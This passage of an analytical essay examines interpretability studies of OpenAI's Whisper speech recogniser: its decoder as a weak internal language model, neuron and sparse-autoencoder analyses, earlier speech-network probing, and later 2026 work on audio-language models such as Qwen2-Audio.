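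These groupings are hard to explain by sound alone, since "cheese" and "rice" have little in common acoustically. They suggest that the decoder groups words by meaning very early. But the clips contained speech, and cross-attention comes before the neurons in each decoder layer, so this experiment doesn't isolate the decoder. Also, a neuron that groups food words doesn't necessarily help predict what comes after them.

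### How weak is weak?

Speech researchers had already put numbers on this question. They call what a recogniser has learned about word sequences its internal language model, and they usually measure it by perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, trained an encoder-decoder recogniser on 30,000 hours of speech and removed the encoder's contribution to the decoder. The decoder's perplexity was then 796.7. Uniform guessing would give about 4,000, and a separate language model trained on the same transcripts reached 30.1. Meng and colleagues concluded that the decoder "does not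 function well as a standalone LM". Even the gain over guessing may reflect only a modest knowledge of language, because knowing which tokens are common would account for some of it.

A poor internal language model can still affect transcripts. When engineers add an external language model to a recogniser, the recogniser's own expectations about text count as well, so Meng and colleagues subtracted them:

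$$\log P(Y \mid X) + \lambda_T \log P_{\text{external}}(Y) - \lambda_I \log P_{\text{internal}}(Y)$$

Here $X$ is the audio, $Y$ is a candidate transcript, and the two $\lambda$s are adjustable weights. On clear LibriSpeech recordings, the subtraction lowered the word error rate from 5.33% to 4.87%.

The measured strength of a decoder's internal language model depends heavily on the method. *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate* (2026) reports an internal perplexity of 110 for another encoder-decoder model, using a small extra network in place of the missing audio input. The data and tokens differ too, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. *Librispeech Transducer Model with Internal Language Model Prior Correction* (2021) replaces the encoder's output with either zeros or its average over the recording. In *Residual Language Model for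 End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022), Tsunoo, Kashiwagi and colleagues warn that such estimates may be inaccurate. According to *DeCRED* (2025), they are only approximate unless the model meets certain mathematical conditions.

Strictly, an internal language model averages the decoder's predictions over all the audio that might accompany a text. Reid uses only padding, which indicates that nobody is speaking, so the predictions she gets reflect both which words the decoder has learned to predict after a given word and how it responds to silence. But Whisper was trained on silence and never on vectors of zeros, so padding may disturb it less than zeros would.

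Larger Whisper models produce more than word pairs when there is nothing to transcribe. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) tested three of them on 1,810 clips of silence, music and other non-speech sounds, and all three produced text for every clip. The paper attributes this to the decoder relying on learned patterns of text when the acoustic evidence is weak. But the decoder does receive evidence that nobody is speaking. Glazer and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the decoder of Whisper large-v3, using 800 clips, half of them without speech. In layers 10 to 28, the classifiers separated speech from non-speech perfectly, even though the researchers had focused on non-speech clips that Whisper transcribed as coherent words.

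For Whisper tiny, "weak language model" means that the decoder has learned which words commonly follow one another and groups some words by meaning. Reid did not measure how well the decoder predicts running text, or show that it can use more than one word of context.

### Does the encoder leave meaning to the decoder?

Reid's claims together suggest that the encoder recognises sounds and the decoder supplies the language. Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, tested a similar idea with French words that sound the same in the singular and plural. In "Elle a perdu les livres", only "les" reveals that "livres" needs an "s". They took 1,000 recordings that Whisper base, small and medium all transcribed correctly and hid the revealing word in one half of the model at a time. Silencing the word in the audio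 barely changed Whisper's confidence in the right spelling, but blanking it in the decoder's text lowered that confidence sharply, even with the audio intact. So for this piece of grammar, the decoder relies on the text it has already written.

Glazer and colleagues (AAAI 2026) reached a different conclusion about Whisper large-v3. They synthesised 700 sentences containing an unlikely word that sounds like a likely one, such as "white lice" in place of "white rice". Whisper wrote the likely word in 153 cases. They re-ran these cases, replacing the activations of individual components with activations recorded from white noise. Disrupting the encoder restored the spoken word in 130 cases (85%), and disrupting the decoder did so in 126. They took this as direct evidence that the bias towards likely words originates in the encoder.

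The numbers don't support so firm a conclusion. The two methods together restored 136 cases, so 120 responded to both and only ten to the encoder alone. The paper also doesn't say whether one successful disruption out of many was enough for a case to count. The encoder has 32 layers with an attention block and a feed-forward block in each, which makes 64 components to try. If each disruption independently had a 3% chance of tipping the output to the spoken word, at least one would succeed in

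$$1 - 0.97^{64} \approx 86\%$$

of cases. The spoken word was presumably a close runner-up already, so a small nudge might do. A useful control would be to count how often the same disruptions spoil words that Whisper had right, and Glazer and colleagues report no such count. There is another possible explanation as well: noise in the encoder blurs the surrounding words, which gives the *decoder* less context to be misled by.

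Reid's second experiment is better evidence that the encoder represents meaning. Reid synthesised 50 words in each of 11 categories, such as fruits, clothing and countries, and trained linear classifiers on the encoder's activations to distinguish two categories. Accuracy rose through the upper layers and averaged 85.6% in the last layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

The paper reports some details inconsistently. The main text mentions 66 pairs of categories and the appendix 47, but 11 categories make 55 pairs. The appendix also says the vectors have 768 numbers, which is the width of Whisper small, not large-v3. Sound could explain part of the result, because many country names end in "-ia" and many professions in "-er", and these two categories had the highest averages in the appendix. Sound probably can't explain all of it, since academic subjects, with their "-ology" and "-ics" endings,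 averaged only 73%. And a classifier can find information that the decoder never uses.

These results are consistent with local attention. A spoken "apple" takes about half a second, so an encoder could represent it as a fruit without attending to much audio beyond the word. But the classifier results do cast doubt on the idea that the encoder handles only sound. Even Reid's small encoder does somewhat more than that. She told Nanda that simple classifiers on its last two layers could apparently detect whether a clip contained speech and whether it was in French.

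Another experiment by Glazer and colleagues suggests that the large decoder is a fairly capable language model. They skipped the encoder's top layers and passed the output of an earlier layer straight to the decoder. With output from around layers 20 to 27, Whisper sometimes began with the right words and then wrote fluent but unrelated text. A recording that began "Yes, I need repose" became "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." From layer 27, it often got stuck repeating itself, and only the last two layers gave correct transcripts.

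Loops also occur in ordinary use, largely because of how the decoder reads the audio. On 102 recordings prone to loops, replacing the cross-attention output in decoder layer 23 with activations from a clean recording stopped 76% of the loops. Doing the same in layer 18 stopped another 13%. Changing the decoder's self-attention or feed-forward blocks had no measurable effect.

The tiny model's encoder has four layers and the larger model's has 32, which may explain much of the disagreement about the encoder. In Glazer and colleagues' results, word categories become clearly separable only around layers 18 to 21. Mohebbi and colleagues found a similar trend when they trained classifiers to detect whether a word was singular or plural. The classifiers did worse on the encoder than on the decoder, but the gap narrowed as the Whisper models grew from six layers to 24. Reid's division of labour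 may well be roughly right for the model she studied but misleading for the largest ones.

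## Was it the first work of its kind, and what followed?

Reid wrote that her study was, as far as she knew, "the first attempt to do interpretability on a multimodal audio-text model". Taken literally, the claim is wrong. Earlier attempts include one of her own, from ten months before, when she and two teammates spent a weekend studying the internals of a larger Whisper model.

### The 2022 hackathon

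In November 2022, less than two months after OpenAI released Whisper, Edward Rees, John Hughes and Reid took part from London in a 48-hour contest. Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon* lists 25 entries to the contest and names Neel Nanda as a co-host. Their entry, *Interpreting Catastrophic Failure Modes in OpenAI's Whisper*, concerned a kind of hallucination in which Whisper repeatedly writes a phrase that nobody said.

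In *Whisper Interpretability*, published on GitHub under the username jplhughes, Hughes tried the logit lens, a technique from text models. It takes the residual stream from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers and converts the vector straight into words. This shows roughly what the model would have written if it had stopped there. The model had 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers. With up to three decoder layers removed, the transcript stayed readable and mostly correct, but it quickly became unreadable beyond that. Removing eight encoder layers did little damage. The output gradually got worse after ten were removed, and it contained repetition and junk after fifteen.

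Hughes thought this looked so much like hallucination that removing layers might be a good way to induce it. The resemblance is weak evidence, since two different faults could produce loops. Hughes also doesn't say how many recordings the team used. The team also examined how attention patterns change during hallucinations.

Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues later proposed running the decoder on a middle encoder layer as a method in *DecoderLens* (October 2023). They found that Whisper's middle encoder layers already give approximately correct transcripts. Glazer and colleagues used much the same procedure when they skipped encoder layers in Whisper large-v3, but they got correct transcripts only from the last two layers. How many layers Whisper can skip and still transcribe correctly seems to depend on the model, the recordings or both.

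The contest's entrants rated one another's work. Based on nine ratings, Rees and colleagues came first for novelty, second for relevance to machine-learning safety, fourth for generality, fifth for interpretability and eleventh for reproducibility. One anonymous judge guessed that the loops came from induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current text and continue it in the same way. These could turn a brief error into endless repetition. Glazer and colleagues' later experiments count against this guess, at least for large-v3. Induction heads are part of self-attention, and the loops stopped when the researchers changed the decoder's cross-attention, not its self-attention.

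### Older attempts to read speech networks

If turning audio into text makes a model multimodal, researchers had been interpreting multimodal models since at least 2017. Belinkov and Glass (2017), in *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, studied DeepSpeech2, which converts a spectrogram directly into letters. They froze the model, ran it on recordings with hand-marked speech sounds and trained a small classifier on each layer to identify the sound at each moment. The classifier chose among 60 labels, and always guessing the most common one would have been right 7.25% of the time. The first convolutional layer improved on the spectrogram, but accuracy dropped sharply after the second. It recovered to 33.67% in the fifth of the seven recurrent layers that follow, then fell again. They concluded that the lowest layers represent speech sounds best,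 and suggested that the top layers have more to do with spelling, which depends on longer stretches of speech.

They also got fairly good accuracy from the raw spectrogram, before any processing by the network. Reid found no "listenable" neurons in Whisper tiny's first two layers, but this result suggests those layers could still hold plenty of phonetic information without any single neuron that a person would recognise by ear.

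Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani's *Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories* (2015) had already found single units that respond to speech sounds, in every layer of a network trained to recognise phonemes. Phoneme-like units are less surprising there than in Whisper, which only had to produce text. The paper also found that units tuned to the same sound respond to different examples of it, so each specialises in one acoustic version. This might explain why Reid's table contains three "w" neurons and two "p" neurons, though she didn't compare the clips that activate them.

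Researchers at the University of Maryland had already done something very similar to the listening that Reid presented as part of her contribution. In 2021 they studied Jasper, a convolutional speech recogniser. For each feature, they collected the 20 half-second clips that activated it most, played them back and counted the words and phonemes in them. They also checked who was speaking, and found that many features in the shallow layers responded almost entirely to men or almost entirely to women. Reid did not check this. Her "m" neuron could respond mainly to an "m" in a low-pitched voice, and a listener focused on the consonant might not notice.

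Others had already computed ideal inputs for neurons, which Reid left to future work. *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (2020) did this for the five second-layer neurons that responded most to the vowel of "cat". The resulting spectrogram was strong around 700 and 1,900 hertz, the frequencies typical of that vowel. For "t", the ideal input was a series of abrupt changes from loud to quiet across most frequencies.

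Earlier studies also lacked a random baseline. *Analyzing analytical methods* reviewed studies of phonemes in neural networks, including those by Nagamine and by Belinkov, and noted that none reported phoneme classification from an untrained copy of the network.

Reid's claim could still hold if "multimodal audio-text model" means only a model that takes in both audio and text. Whisper's decoder takes the transcript so far as input, and DeepSpeech2 has no such decoder. But other researchers had already looked inside Whisper. For *Whisper-AT* (July 2023), Gong, Khurana and colleagues froze Whisper large and trained a linear classifier on each of its 32 encoder layers to recognise 50 kinds of everyday sound. Background sounds could be identified better from Whisper's layers than from those of the other recognisers they tested. Whisper's deep layers kept this information, while in the other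 models it faded with depth. The researchers had expected a recogniser that copes well with noise to discard it.

Gong and colleagues concluded that Whisper first encodes the type of noise and then uses that information to transcribe the speech. Their evidence for the second step is that Whisper tends to transcribe more accurately under the kinds of noise that the classifier recognises well. This correlation doesn't show that the decoder uses the information. Still, their result makes Reid's two white-noise neurons and her microphone neuron seem less unusual.

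Researchers had also studied models that combine two kinds of input. *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech* (2017) analysed phonemes inside a network that matches speech with images. In 2021 Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described a neuron in CLIP, a model of images and text, that responds to pictures of spiders, to Spider-Man and to an image of the word "spider". Reid examined sound in Whisper's encoder and words in its decoder, but didn't look for a unit that represents the same thing in both forms.

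Reid was probably the first to label individual neurons in Whisper by ear, and may well have been the first to train a sparse autoencoder on a speech model. Sharkey and his colleagues had published their interim report in December 2022, using artificial data. Reid had early access to the idea because Sharkey was her mentor, and her blog post of 5 September 2023 included dictionary entries from Whisper. Cunningham and colleagues posted their paper on text models later that month. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* followed in October and brought the method to a much wider audience. When Aparin and colleagues reviewed the use of sparse autoencoders on audio in 2026, they listed only one earlier paper, a 2025 study of music.

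### How others received it

The post reached 116 points on LessWrong and drew 13 comments, four of them replies from Reid. Apollo Research later linked to it in a list of project ideas and in a review of its own first year. Two readers asked for the code, which Reid said was not yet ready to share. Another reader eventually linked to a repository with some of the code, but didn't know whether it could be used to rerun the experiments.

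One commenter, momom2, found no significant risk that the study would speed up AI capabilities, but thought every interpretability paper should explain why its authors don't expect others to use it to improve AI systems unsafely. Nanda replied that he wasn't concerned because Whisper was "sufficiently far from the systems pushing the capability frontier". He seems to have been right about this study. Later researchers did use similar methods to improve Whisper, but the improvement was that it less often transcribed words nobody had said, which seems harmless.

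Academic papers have described the study in two incompatible ways. Glazer and colleagues called it the first large-scale interpretability analysis of Whisper, excluding Whisper-AT and similar work because it "did not target model interpretability". Aparin and colleagues mention only "informal Whisper analyses", without naming anyone. "Informal" is more accurate, since Reid's table covers 50 neurons and her attention experiments used a single recording. Aparin and colleagues used about 500 times as much audio as her 10,000 clips contain.

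Glazer and colleagues also write that it is "well established" that Whisper's decoder works as a weak language model, and they cite Reid's post as one of two sources. This is more worrying than the label, because her one-word prompts to the smallest Whisper model can't establish the claim for larger ones, although it may be true of them.

### Does the safety argument hold?

Reid argued that, for safety, researchers first need to understand the representations that enter a multimodal model. When a LessWrong reader asked how hard it would be to join Whisper to the language model Llama, she answered that using Whisper's encoder with Llama as the decoder would be "very easy", given enough computing power and data. Developers have since built models of this kind, so the encoder has become an input stage for more capable systems, as her argument required. Qwen2-Audio, for example, combines a frozen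 Whisper large-v3 encoder with a language model of about seven billion parameters, according to Glazer and colleagues.

The need to understand the encoder first is less clear. On Glazer and colleagues' 700 sentences with an unlikely word, Qwen2-Audio output the likelier word instead in 251 cases, compared with 153 for Whisper large-v3. If the two models share an encoder, the extra errors must arise after it, where Reid expected the "more cognitive" processing to happen, so studying the encoder alone would not reveal them.

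Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026) studied that later part directly in *AR&D*. They trained sparse autoencoders on three layers of Qwen2-Audio's language model, using about 118,000 audio clips. For each dictionary entry, they picked four clips on which it was active strongly and for much of the clip. One AI model captioned the clips and another condensed the captions into a name. This automates what Reid did by ear. The researchers also ran a control that Reid lacked, in which they chose the clips at random. The resulting names matched the reference labels for a set of everyday sounds with a score of 0.15 out of 1, against 0.60 for the full method.

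Expert listeners also rated the names of 50 concepts, giving them an average of 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.13 for names based on the model's original activations. However, the 50 concepts came from entries that had already passed a filter for coherence, whereas Reid took her 50 neurons in order. The original activations were also coordinates of the residual stream, and there is little reason to expect those to be meaningful. Feed-forward neurons would have been a harder comparison.

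Faisal and colleagues then altered entries connected with emotion and checked whether the model's answers changed. The answer went from neutral to happy for 75% of clips, from sad to happy for 68% and from happy to angry for 47%. The same procedure on the original coordinates changed the answer for between 4% and 13% of clips. The researchers point out that "I'm fine" means different things in a cheerful and an angry voice. This is perhaps the best argument for Reid's position, because someone who monitored only the words entering such a model would miss the difference.

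In *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), Cho, Yoo and colleagues examined how models respond when audio and text disagree. For example, a recording might say that open stations appear in normal font while the written prompt says that closed stations do. The model must then choose between "open" and "closed". Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70% of the time when the text came last, but split almost evenly between the two when the audio came last. Ultravox, a model built on Llama, followed the text more often in either order.

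To find out why, they estimated how much each attention head and feed-forward neuron contributed to answering from text alone or from audio alone. For each kind of input they kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance, and called it a circuit. They then removed the text circuit and repeated the conflict test:

| Detail in conflict | Qwen2-Audio follows audio: intact | Text circuit removed | Ultravox follows audio: intact | Text circuit removed |
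|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 33% | 82% | 37% | 92% |
| Negation | 40% | 67% | 22% | 81% |
| Number | 44% | 85% | 18% | 95% |
| Time | 37% | 79% | 36% | 93% |

The models had evidently kept the spoken information even when they answered from the text. Cho and colleagues also claim that the text circuit actively suppresses the audio, but the results in the table could occur without suppression. If text and audio each made a different answer more likely, and the text usually had the stronger effect, removing the text would produce the same results.

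Their comparison of the two circuits bears more directly on Reid's argument. In Qwen2-Audio, the components that process the spoken sentence barely overlap with those that process the written one, and swapping the two sets reduced performance to nearly chance. The components that later process the question and write the answer overlap heavily between speech and text, and are largely interchangeable. So Reid was right that sound needs its own study at the input stage. But if a model does its later reasoning in a form common to speech and text, researchers may be able to examine that reasoning with tools from text models, even if they understand the audio encoder poorly.

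Those tools may need adapting for other kinds of input. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which Sharkey co-wrote, presents a toolkit for image and video models. It reports that sparse autoencoders on CLIP needed 500 or more active entries per image patch. Sparse autoencoders on a small text model need 12 to 74 per token.

None of this work has yet studied the danger that Reid named. Whisper tiny transcribes speech, and she didn't test it for deceptive or harmful computation. The 2026 studies concern emotion, everyday sounds and conflicting instructions. The closest result to hidden knowledge comes from Glazer and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier on the Whisper encoder to tell whether a speaker was male or female. It was right 94.6% of the time, while Qwen2-Audio, when asked, was right 87.8%. The gap shows that a model's answers can leave out information that its encoder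 holds, but the model may be reading its encoder imperfectly rather than concealing what it knows.
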